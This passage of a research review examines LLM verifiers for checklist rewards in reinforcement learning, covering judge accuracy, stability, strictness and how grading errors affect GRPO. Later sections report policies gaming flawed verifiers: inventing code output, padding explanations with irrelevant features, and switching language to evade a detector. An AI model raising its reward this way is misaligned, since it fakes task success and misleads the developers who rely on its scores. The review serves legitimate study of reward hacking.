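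Where Lee and colleagues report a judge's results by label, F1 is high on "yes", lower on "no" and by far the lowest on "partial". If Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has an F1 of about 0.9 on "yes", its scores on "no" and "partial" must average about 0.5, with "partial" the lower. Macro-F1 for the better judges is a little above the 0.53 to 0.57 that Sharma and colleagues found for three-level grading of research reports.

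Most of the judges label a partially met constraint "yes" more often than "partial". The bus letter would then get full credit for tone despite a slang phrase, and the policy would earn no extra reward for removing the phrase.

Mistakes on unmet and partially met constraints also have a disproportionate effect on training, because easy constraints that the policy always meets raise a judge's accuracy but don't affect the update.

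Accuracy also depends on how often the responses fail to fully meet the constraints. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of fully met constraints and 40% of the rest. Its accuracy is 82.5% when 85% of the constraints are fully met, as in MCJudgeBench, but only 65% when half of them are. The models trained in ACE-RL are similar in size to Qwen3-4B-Instruct but have to write much longer texts, so failures may well be more common and the verifier less accurate.

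A third of macro-F1 depends on the 33 partial constraints, so getting one more of them right can raise the score by almost 0.01. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between judges could easily be chance.

### Reasoning, repeats and rewording

Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.051 for all four judges tested with and without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained the most, but its accuracy fell. One would expect this if reasoning made the judge less likely to say yes, so that it caught more failures but also wrongly marked more passes as failures.

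Reasoning did not generally make the judges' verdicts more stable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned first, the share of constraints whose verdict changed across five repeats rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. The share also rose for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how a judge settles borderline cases. A judge that samples new reasoning each time can reach either verdict, while one that answers immediately may give the same verdict every time.

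The figures for five repeats overstate how much one grading differs from another, because a verdict has several chances to change. Lee and colleagues also report how often any two runs disagree, and these rates are about half as high. For Qwen3.5-4B, two runs disagree on 12.8% of constraints. With ACE-RL's average of 5.48 constraints per instruction, two gradings of the same response would differ on about 0.7 verdicts on average, compared with fewer than 0.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning.

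ACE-RL's own verifier, Qwen3-8B, was not among the judges. The closest judge to it was Qwen3.5-4B, which is newer and smaller and ran without reasoning or written analysis. The analysis that ACE-RL's verifier writes may make it more accurate and could make it either more or less stable.

Measured between two runs, repeating the same call changes fewer verdicts than rewording the response in six of the eleven cases. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewording generally disturbs verdicts less than repetition, but they measure repetition over five runs, which gives verdicts more chances to change. The rewording tests also ran with much less randomness, so the wording of a response clearly has an effect of its own.

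The new prompts caused a different problem for Llama 3.2 3B, which gave some replies that the program couldn't read. It changed its verdict on 10.5% of constraints, or 27.6% if unreadable replies also count as changes. In training, these replies would be garbled grades, and ACE-RL's definition of the reward has no rule for them.

Rewording the prompt or response corrected wrong verdicts about as often as it made correct ones wrong, so the instability looks more like noise than a consistent loss of accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, the split was exactly even in both cases. Some judges were less balanced. GPT-5.2 without reasoning went from right to wrong in 64% of these changes when the prompt was reworded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from wrong to right in 69% when the response was reworded.

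The judges' stability also varied with the type of constraint. For several of the proprietary judges, rewording most often changed verdicts on faithfulness, meaning whether a response stays true to a text supplied with the instruction. Some were also unstable on whether claims were true or plausible. Verdicts on surface features, such as format or required words, tended to be more stable. The two open models were unstable on a wider range of constraint types when a call was repeated.

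Lee and colleagues report these results for stability but not for accuracy, so judges may not be most accurate on the types they grade most consistently. For example, a verifier that is bad at counting words may make the same mistake every time. Peng and colleagues' test suggests that this is a real danger, since QwQ-32B did much worse than code at checking constraints that code can check.

Most judges were least stable on instructions with only two constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that short lists may divide the task less explicitly and leave the boundaries between the three labels less distinct. If so, a few broad checklist items are likely to produce noisier verdicts than many narrow ones.

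### Repeatable but wrong

Studies of overall judgments show the same gap between stability and correctness, although their numbers don't apply directly to verdicts on constraints. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two responses. Each model compared the same pair 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's choices differed from its most common choice for that pair.

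The instability behind this average was concentrated in a minority of difficult comparisons. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge. The worst task reached 56%, which is possible because ties count as a third outcome.

Yagubyan chose pairs of responses that were similar in quality, and the judges' overall scores for them averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the responses in each pair also varied at random, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever came first. A constraint verdict can't be affected by order in this way because it concerns only one response. For constraint verdicts, the equivalent of a close pair is a response near the boundary between two grades, such as a letter with one mildly informal phrase.

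Repeating the call and taking the majority verdict reduces this kind of noise. It took 11 votes on average for the majority to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time, and 15 for the least stable questions. Making the judge's output as deterministic as possible reduced the changes in verdict but didn't eliminate them. The 50-vote majority is only the judge's usual answer, and this test doesn't show whether it is right.

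*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) compared the usual scores of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with human scores. Nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and each model scored every response three times with the same rubric. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3%.

Their scores nevertheless correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. On the questions about following instructions, the correlation with human scores was 0.46 for Llama and only 0.15 for Qwen.

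Both models also scored too high, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by 9.5. Llama's average absolute error was 27.7 points, so most of its error came from this consistent upward bias. Averaging repeated scores would not remove the bias.

Agreement between models can't replace agreement with people. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, well above either one's correlation with the human scores. A study that measures a verifier's errors against a panel of other models can therefore miss the mistakes they all share.

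These are overall scores from old, small judges, and the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model whose typical answer was 77 characters long. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' sampling temperature, which controls randomness, and a low temperature would make identical scores much more likely. The results show that a stable judge can be badly wrong, but they don't measure how often current verifiers are badly wrong.

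Evidence from a verifier used in training is more encouraging. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems using yes/no verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B, also one of Dash and colleagues' verifiers. Two authors graded 664 rubric items that the verifier also graded, covering 100 solutions from different stages of training.

The verifier's verdicts matched the human verdicts on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When it graded ten of the solutions ten times each, its verdicts matched one another 98.3% of the time. Random variation can therefore explain only a small part of its disagreement with people, and taking a majority vote over repeated gradings would remove little of it.

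Because each problem has a known answer, Xie and colleagues could compare the verdicts with the correctness of the solutions as well as with human opinion. The verifier judged that solutions with the right answer met 74% of the recommended reasoning steps, while the others met 25%. This gap is good evidence that the verdicts measure something real. The same check can't be done for qualities that have no known answer, such as whether a letter is persuasive.

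### Too strict or too lenient

In the most striking disagreement with people, the LLM verdicts were stricter than the human ones. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three machine learning experts assessed plans from the model before and after training. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the same rubric items with yes/no verdicts.

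The judges missed few of the failures that experts saw, but they also reported many that experts didn't. They agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most of the experts marked an item as violated. When most experts marked an item as satisfied, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time, depending on the judge and on which model wrote the plan.

The experts and GPT-5 both scored the trained model's plans higher than the untrained model's, but they differed widely on how good the plans were. The experts marked about 80% of the items as satisfied in the trained model's plans and 74% in the untrained model's. On the full set of machine learning goals, GPT-5 gave the trained model 23% and the untrained model 18%.

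Much of this gap probably comes from different ideas of what "satisfied" means. The judges had to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan violated any of seven general guidelines, including that it be specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. For example, one rubric is for a system that improves the documentation of software tools, and one of its items requires the system to be fully automated. A plan that describes an automated process could still fail this item with the judges if that part of the plan was not well justified.

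Goel and colleagues suspect that the experts and the judges interpreted partial fulfillment differently. With only two grades available, the experts seem to have passed partly satisfied items, and the judges seem to have failed them. A middle grade might have reduced some of these disagreements to half a point.

Agreement between judges also depends on what they are assessing. The judges agreed fairly well on whether a plan covered everything in a rubric item (kappa of 0.57 to 0.63), but much less on whether it justified its choices well (kappa of about 0.20 to 0.35). A well-justified plan is hard to define, and judges that apply different standards will disagree even if each is consistent.

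Some judges are also stricter than others. Given the same prompt and the same plans from the untrained model, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 36% of the items as satisfied and GPT-5 marked 18%. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 would halve the scores without any change in the policy.

Goel and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to grade the plans during training. They found that models small enough to run on their own hardware, including this one, were often too lenient when they graded rubric items directly, so they told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses first. This made it stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude Sonnet 4's. The stricter grades aren't necessarily closer to human judgment, because Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with only about a third of the experts' "satisfied" labels.

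In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 to grade written answers from university entrance exams in Portuguese, and the main problem was leniency. Their yes/no criteria mostly check whether an answer includes particular points. For example, one criterion for a question about muscle contraction checks whether the answer names the two proteins involved, actin and myosin.

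Two reviewers graded 200 of the criteria by hand. The judge, Sabiá-4, agreed with one of them on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. The judge's most common error was giving credit that a response had not earned. Santos and colleagues had refined its prompt by studying where it disagreed with human annotations, so these figures may be somewhat higher than an untested prompt would achieve.

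They consider leniency the lesser fault in a benchmark that only has to rank models, but it is more serious in a training reward.

The three studies of yes/no verdicts give very different pictures of how reliable judges are:

| Study | Task | Agreement with people | Kappa | Direction of most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Mathematics solutions | 89% | 0.76 | Not reported |
| Santos and colleagues | Exam answers | 87–90% | 0.64–0.69 | Too lenient |
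| Goel and colleagues | Research plans | 39–59% | 0.10–0.25 | Too strict |

The studies differ in task, judges and prompt wording, so they can't show which of these matters most. But agreement is clearly higher when a criterion names a particular fact or step than when it asks for an opinion about quality. Most instruction-following constraints probably fall between the two. It is easy to tell whether a response includes a required section, but judging whether its argument is persuasive is more like judging whether a research plan is well justified.

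Even simple constraints can cause disagreement if the wording is ambiguous. One MCJudgeBench instruction asks for a video game's age rating followed by an explanation of at most 50 characters. The response gives only the rating, and the annotators marked the limit as not met because there was no explanation to measure. A judge could reasonably answer yes because an absent explanation doesn't exceed 50 characters, and the benchmark would count this as false credit. Adding a rule for such cases to the judge's prompt would probably fix the problem more easily than using a better judge.

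### Training the verifier

A laboratory can train the verifier to match human grading instead of adjusting its prompt. He et al. did this for RIFL, starting with Llama 4 Maverick. They paid annotators to decide whether a response met each item in a rubric and explain why. For a response about hikes, an annotator might answer no and explain that the trail names are in bold but lack the italics the user asked for.

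The verifier's training had two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate the annotators' explanations and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. In the second, it graded responses to about 14,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators'. This reward is more reliable than the one used to train the policy, because a program can compare the verifier's yes or no with a human label.

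He and colleagues then compared the verdicts with human labels that they had kept out of training. The metric is the average F1 score:

| Verifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick before training | 0.515 |
| After supervised training | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

Supervised training accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The finished verifier matches o3-mini, the OpenAI reasoning model that grades the AdvancedIF benchmark. Their 73% is an F1 score, not the share of verdicts that are correct. It can't be compared with the macro-F1 scores in MCJudgeBench, because He et al. don't say exactly what their average covers, and MCJudgeBench has three labels and a different mix of successes and failures.

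The result suggests that human labels can compensate for much of a verifier's lack of skill. Peng and colleagues improved their small verifier more cheaply by training it on a larger model's grades, but this method also teaches the verifier the larger model's mistakes.

Some of RIFL's gain may come from learning the annotators' conventions rather than from reading the responses better. The held-out labels come from the same annotation project as the training labels, so a verifier that learns how these annotators treat a nearly met criterion will score higher on both. This is useful if the policy's users would judge such criteria the same way. If they are more forgiving, like the experts who read the research plans, the trained verifier will be consistently too strict.

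## What random and systematic grading errors do to training

A verifier that is equally strict with every response may do little harm to training, while a more accurate one can ruin it if the policy learns to trigger its mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or the response. For example, a verifier that passes 30% of unpersuasive bus letters, whatever they contain, makes random errors. If it instead passes only the unpersuasive letters that quote a statistic, its errors are systematic.

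### How averaging reduces noise

A yes/no verdict that comes out as yes with probability $\mu$ has a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is never more than 1/4. For the mean of $K$ independent verdicts, this gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \leq \frac{1}{4K}$$

Dash and colleagues base their case for checklists partly on this bound. With five constraints, the variance is at most 0.05, a fifth of the 0.25 maximum for a single verdict. The bound also holds for three-level verdicts, because that maximum applies to any score between 0 and 1.

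The verdicts on one response are unlikely to be independent, though. If each has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big)$$

With $K = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the variance falls only to 60% of a single verdict's, whereas independent verdicts would reduce it to 20%. A longer checklist hardly helps, since the variance cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$.

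Errors are likely to be correlated when a verifier grades the whole checklist in one call, as in ACE-RL. One reason is the halo effect, and another is that all the verdicts depend on the same reading of the letter. If the verifier mistakes a slogan quoted in the letter for the writer's own words, it may wrongly mark down both tone and persuasion. Grading each item in a separate call may not prevent this, because the same model can misread the slogan the same way each time.

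*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It measured how strongly a judge's scores for different traits of an essay moved together after a statistical model had removed what the essay's quality explained. The correlation averaged 0.264 across judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. At 0.264, averaging five verdicts would leave 41% of the error variance of a single verdict. Essay traits are broader than most constraints, so the figure for a checklist could be quite different.

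Correlated errors aren't a sufficient reason to grade constraints separately. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judges and found that grading each criterion in a separate call lowered macro-F1 by 3.0 points when the judges had to explain their verdicts, but by only 0.2 points when they didn't. ACE-RL's verifier explains each verdict, so grading all the constraints together may make it more accurate even if its errors become more correlated. However, the criteria in *PRIMEAPE* were general qualities such as truthfulness and relevance, so the result may not apply to ACE-RL's constraints.

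### Partial credit as a source of error

Averaging verdicts also changes what the reward measures. Dash and colleagues take strict success as the ideal and ask when a checklist reward gives an update closer to that ideal than a holistic verdict does. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the response really meets constraint $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The strict target, the partial-credit target and the gap between them are

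$$S = Y_1 Y_2 \cdots Y_K, \qquad \bar{S} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k, \qquad \Delta = \bar{S} - S$$

A letter that meets three of its four constraints has $S = 0$ and $\bar{S} = 0.75$, so the gap is 0.75. The gap is zero for a letter that meets all four or none.

The holistic verifier passes a fraction $p$ of the responses that meet every constraint and rejects a fraction $q$ of those that miss at least one. The checklist verifier credits a fraction $p'$ of the constraints that responses meet and rejects a fraction $q'$ of those they don't. In a basic policy-gradient update, the reward multiplies the change that would make the response more likely, so an error in the reward produces a proportional error in the update.

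The theorem states that, for a given response, the checklist's expected squared error is no larger than the holistic verifier's if either of these conditions holds:

$$S = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad p' \geq p$$

$$S = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \leq 1 - q, \qquad \text{where } \alpha' = p' + q' - 1$$

The first condition covers responses that meet every constraint. It requires only that the checklist verifier mark a met constraint as met at least as reliably as the holistic verifier marks a perfect response as correct.

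The second covers all other responses, which should get a reward of 0. The term in brackets is the average reward the checklist gives them, and $1/(4K)$ bounds the checklist's noise. On the right, $1-q$ is how often the holistic verifier wrongly gives such a response full marks. The proof assumes independent verdicts and random errors, so it doesn't cover a verifier that tends to favor responses because they contain a statistic.

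Dash and colleagues estimated the error rates by having both of their verifiers grade responses from the untrained policy and comparing the verdicts with those of IFEval's programs.

| Verifier | Grading | Credits what is correct | Rejects what is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Holistic | 47.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Checklist | 87.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Holistic | 55.2% | 70.9% |
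| GPT-OSS-120B | Checklist | 86.0% | 71.2% |

Both verifiers easily satisfy the first condition. The holistic rates may look worse than they are, because the programs check only part of what a user asks for. For example, if a user asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase, a response listing *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the programs, but a holistic verifier may reject it on the grounds that these are political fiction.

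The second condition is much harder to satisfy. With the 20B verifier and four constraints, it holds for a letter that meets one constraint (0.25 against a limit of 0.34) but not for one that meets two (0.40) or three (0.59). A longer checklist reduces only the noise term. If a failed response meets more than about half of its constraints, the holistic verdict has the smaller error regardless of the number of constraints.

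Dash and colleagues report that a simpler condition, which compares average errors and ignores noise, holds for 81.5% of responses with either verifier. For a failed response, that condition is $\alpha'\Delta \leq q' - q$. To satisfy it with the 20B verifier's rates, the response would have to meet fewer than one constraint in ten. The 81.5% must therefore consist almost entirely of responses that meet every constraint or none, which would explain why the figure is the same for both verifiers.

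So the theorem gives little support to checklists for partly successful responses, which are the ones partial credit is supposed to help with. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the theorem counts all partial credit as error and leaves out its main benefit, giving the policy something to learn from when no response in a group succeeds completely. The theorem also counts a constant inflation of the reward as error, even though GRPO removes it.

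### Which errors GRPO cancels

Suppose a response really meets a fraction $f$ of its constraints. The 20B verifier credits 87.3% of those and, because it rejects only 71.7% of the others, 28.3% of the rest. The expected reward is therefore

$$0.873f + 0.283(1-f) = 0.283 + 0.590f$$

On average, a letter that meets all four constraints gets a reward of 0.87, one that meets three gets 0.73, and one that meets none gets 0.28. These rewards are too high for bad letters and too low for good ones, but letters that meet more constraints still get higher rewards on average.

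If an error turns every reward $R_i$ in a GRPO group into $a + bR_i$, with $b$ positive, then the group's mean becomes $a + b\mu$ and its standard deviation becomes $b\sigma$, so the advantage is

$$\frac{(a + bR_i) - (a + b\mu)}{b\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The advantages don't change, so on average the 20B verifier's inflation of 0.283 and its compression by a factor of 0.590 both disappear. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds the same factor in several analyses of noisy rewards. The factor is the rate of deserved credit minus the rate of false credit, here 0.873 − 0.283 = 0.590. If it is zero, the verdicts contain no information, and if it is negative, the policy learns to fail the checklist items.

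Noise remains around the average. Suppose one letter meets three of its four constraints, another meets two of its four, and the 20B verifier's errors are independent. The better letter gets the higher reward 55% of the time, the two tie 30% of the time, and the worse letter gets the higher reward 15% of the time. Over thousands of groups, the better letters still earn more reward on average, so random errors mainly slow learning. The noise also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which shrinks the part of each advantage that reflects real quality.

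This cancellation requires every constraint to have the same error rates. If constraint $k$ has its own factor $\alpha_k$, the expected reward is a constant plus $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \alpha_k Y_k$, which is a checklist with unintended weights. For example, if the factor is 0.9 for the closing phrase and 0.2 for the word limit, the closing phrase counts 4.5 times as much as the word limit.

Errors can also be correlated within a group of responses. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for a small model's answers to mathematics problems, graded by rules. Errors on the eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so by the formula above, eight answers give only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problem. If the verifier passes every bus letter in a group on the word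 limit, the mistake cancels and only the other constraints affect the update.

Systematic errors differ from random ones because they can change which responses score highest, and they favor the same kind of response each time. Suppose a group contains eight letters that meet every constraint except persuasion, and the verifier wrongly passes the two that quote an invented statistic. Those two get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1.73, while the other six get 0.75 and an advantage of −0.58. Only two of the 32 verdicts are wrong, so the verifier is 94% accurate on this group, yet the entire update favors the two letters it wrongly passed. Averaging can't remove this error, and the next group will probably contain more invented statistics.

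### Errors with three levels

When verdicts have three levels, even random errors can change which responses score highest. The invented figures below show how often a verifier gives each verdict for each grade a response can deserve. Like most of the judges in MCJudgeBench, this verifier labels a partially met constraint as fully met more often than as partially met.

| Deserved grade | Verdict: fully met | Verdict: partially met | Verdict: not met | Average score |
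|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully met (1) | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Partially met (0.5) | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.65 |
| Not met (0) | 15% | 20% | 65% | 0.25 |

If the average scores are shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the middle grade becomes $(0.65 - 0.25)/(0.90 - 0.25)$, or about 0.62. GRPO cancels the shift and the scale but not this change to the middle grade. On average, the policy is trained as if the verifier were perfect and the middle grade were worth 0.62.

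A value above 0.5 favors letters that partly meet every requirement over letters that fully meet some and miss others. Going from partly to fully formal now raises the average verdict by only 0.25, compared with 0.40 for going from informal to partly formal, so training puts less pressure on the policy to remove its last slang phrase.

A yes/no verifier with fixed error rates can't distort the reward in this way, because any two average scores become 0 and 1 after rescaling. A stricter three-level verifier would instead push the middle grade below 0.5.

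### Experiments with random errors

Researchers have tested these ideas by adding deliberate errors to exact rewards during training. None of the experiments covered here uses three-level checklist verdicts. In the closest one, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*) trained models to write short Python programs. Each program is run against three tests, and the reward is the share it passes, apart from a penalty for leaving out the code block. The tests therefore work like a yes/no checklist.

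They reversed 10% of the test results in four patterns. The table gives the best score each policy reached on 90 other problems, graded without errors. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
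| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group do the least harm. Reversing every test result in a group reverses the advantages. If this happens to 10% of groups, the policy gets the correct update 90% of the time and its opposite 10% of the time, which averages to 80% of the correct update. Errors in single responses instead scramble the order within a group.

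The last two rows are a rare test of whether correlated errors on one response are worse than independent ones, but the results are unclear. Qwen did slightly better with correlated errors and GLM did slightly worse, and most of these settings have only one or two runs. Independent errors also affect more responses, with 27% of programs getting at least one wrong test result, compared with 10% for correlated errors.

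The title's optimistic conclusion rests mostly on errors that reverse every verdict in a group. With Qwen3 8B, the best score was still 0.896 when 20% of groups were reversed and 0.880 at 30%, but it dropped to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. A real verifier is very unlikely to reverse all its verdicts on a prompt, so these results are a poor guide to how much error a checklist reward can tolerate. The results for errors on single responses are more relevant, and they show that even a 10% error rate lowers the score by three to five points.

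In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that extra computing can't make up for a bad verifier and that false negatives (right answers that don't get credit) do more harm than false positives (wrong answers that do). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a single right-or-wrong reward per answer. They varied both error rates from 0 to 50% and sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers to each problem.

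Their results are closer to those of Plesner and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. An equation fitted to the final accuracy of the larger model predicts a loss of about one point when both error rates are 30%, 18 points when both are 40% and 42 points when both are 50%. Sampling 32 answers instead of 8 adds about 7 points. Sampling more answers can therefore make up for moderate noise, but not for verdicts that are close to random.

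The evidence that false negatives are worse is weak. For the larger model, the fitted equation predicts only about a two-point difference in accuracy between 50% false positives alone and 50% false negatives alone. For the smaller model, it predicts more harm from false positives at every rate tested. The larger model's equation also predicts that a verifier with 30% false positives beats a perfect one by about 7 points, which is hard to believe. Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about that result, and each setting had a single run. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, false positives did more harm. With equally informative verdicts, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

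Random errors do far more damage when the verifier picks a single best answer than they do in training, because one wrong verdict can decide the choice, whereas training averages over many groups. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a perfect verifier choosing among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem was right 77% of the time. Reversing 10% of its verdicts reduced that to 53%, and reversing 30% reduced it to 29%.

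### Experiments with errors the policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with a yes/no reward. With an exact verifier, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning.

Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, even in an extreme test where the verifier rejected every answer in English. At first, nearly all correct answers got no reward. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to use repetitive English words that the language detector failed to identify as English. Both policies could then learn arithmetic from the reward.

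False positives gave much worse results. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled. In two other runs, it accepted any response containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for exact rewards.

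The two words had such different effects because of what else came with them. A policy can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum. To use the word "python", the policies wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under an exact verifier:

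$$C(t) = \frac{\sum_i h_i A^*_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if response $i$ contains trigger $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $A^*_i$ is the response's advantage under exact grading. Common triggers with a negative $C(t)$ tended to make training collapse, and those with a positive $C(t)$ tended to make it stall. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared, because exact rewards for correct answers discouraged them. An invented statistic might have a positive value if letters that include one are usually better argued. Persuasion would then improve for a while before stalling.

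The initial error rate poorly predicted how much the errors harmed training. When the verifier accepted answers that were too high but not those that were too low (or the reverse), it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted both, but the trained policy was worse. Using an exact verifier at every tenth step mostly fixed the stalled runs, but the collapsing run needed one at every second step.

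Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested errors more like those of a real grader. Their policies, with about 4 billion parameters, explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. A program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is an F1 score, so it penalizes both missing and irrelevant features. Each run had 150 steps and started from a policy with a true score of 0.731.

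| Training verifier | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated security rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

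(Two scores are from separate runs.) The second and third verifiers give scores that are too high because they ignore irrelevant features. The policies learned to pad their explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. In the first of the two sufficiency runs, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. A checklist that covers only whether a letter includes certain points would have the same weakness.

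The outdated rule often gave the wrong score but still ranked most explanations correctly. It did little harm, as expected from GRPO's normalization. The language model was also harmless, perhaps because it was slightly too strict on average and seldom preferred the worse of two explanations.

Random errors still hurt training here. The runs with 15% noise ended about as low as the runs with padding. With ten features, a 15% error rate means that about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading, so it makes sense that the damage was worse than the rate suggests. The main practical difference is that the noisy verifier gave low scores, which a developer would notice, while the generous verifiers gave near-perfect ones.

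The size of the damage from padding is uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. The policy always ended with a lower score than the one trained on exact rewards. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and in three runs it was within two standard errors.

### Why the conclusions differ

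Studies that found verifier errors tolerable mostly added random errors, while those that found collapse used false positives that a policy could learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their survey that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The harm also depends on how finely the errors are spread, since reversing whole groups did less harm than reversing single test results, and small errors on each of ten features spoiled most explanations.

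Language model verifiers probably make both kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. Both verifiers correctly identified over 90% of real passes, but the smaller one more often predicted a pass when the program failed. Each result comes from one run.

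The 20B verifier's rates of 87.3% and 71.7% are averages over responses from an untrained policy. They would be the same whether the verifier gave false credit at random or to every letter with a statistic. Dash and colleagues trained on that verifier's verdicts and still achieved most of the gain from exact rewards, so its mistakes can't have been very easy to exploit on constraints that programs can check. A policy has more room to find exploitable mistakes when it is graded on tone or persuasion.

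Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a verifier before training by measuring how often it gives the worse of two responses the higher score and whether its scores are too high on average. Testing a checklist verifier this way would require pairs of letters with trusted grades, including letters padded with irrelevant or invented material.

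## How policies raise the score without giving better answers

In most of the experiments in the previous section, researchers built the errors into the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, looks for errors that policies find on their own. It describes how a policy can raise its score either by writing responses that the verifier credits by mistake or by satisfying a correctly applied rubric that leaves out something important.

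### False credit during training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical questions and, in separate runs, on scientific ones. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model, as the verifier, and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both verifiers graded the whole rubric in one call, marking each item yes or no.

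Every 25 training steps, three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. They used the same rubrics and prompt as the verifier, so any difference from the verifier's scores had to come from the graders.

The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only items that the verifier has begun to credit since the last check:

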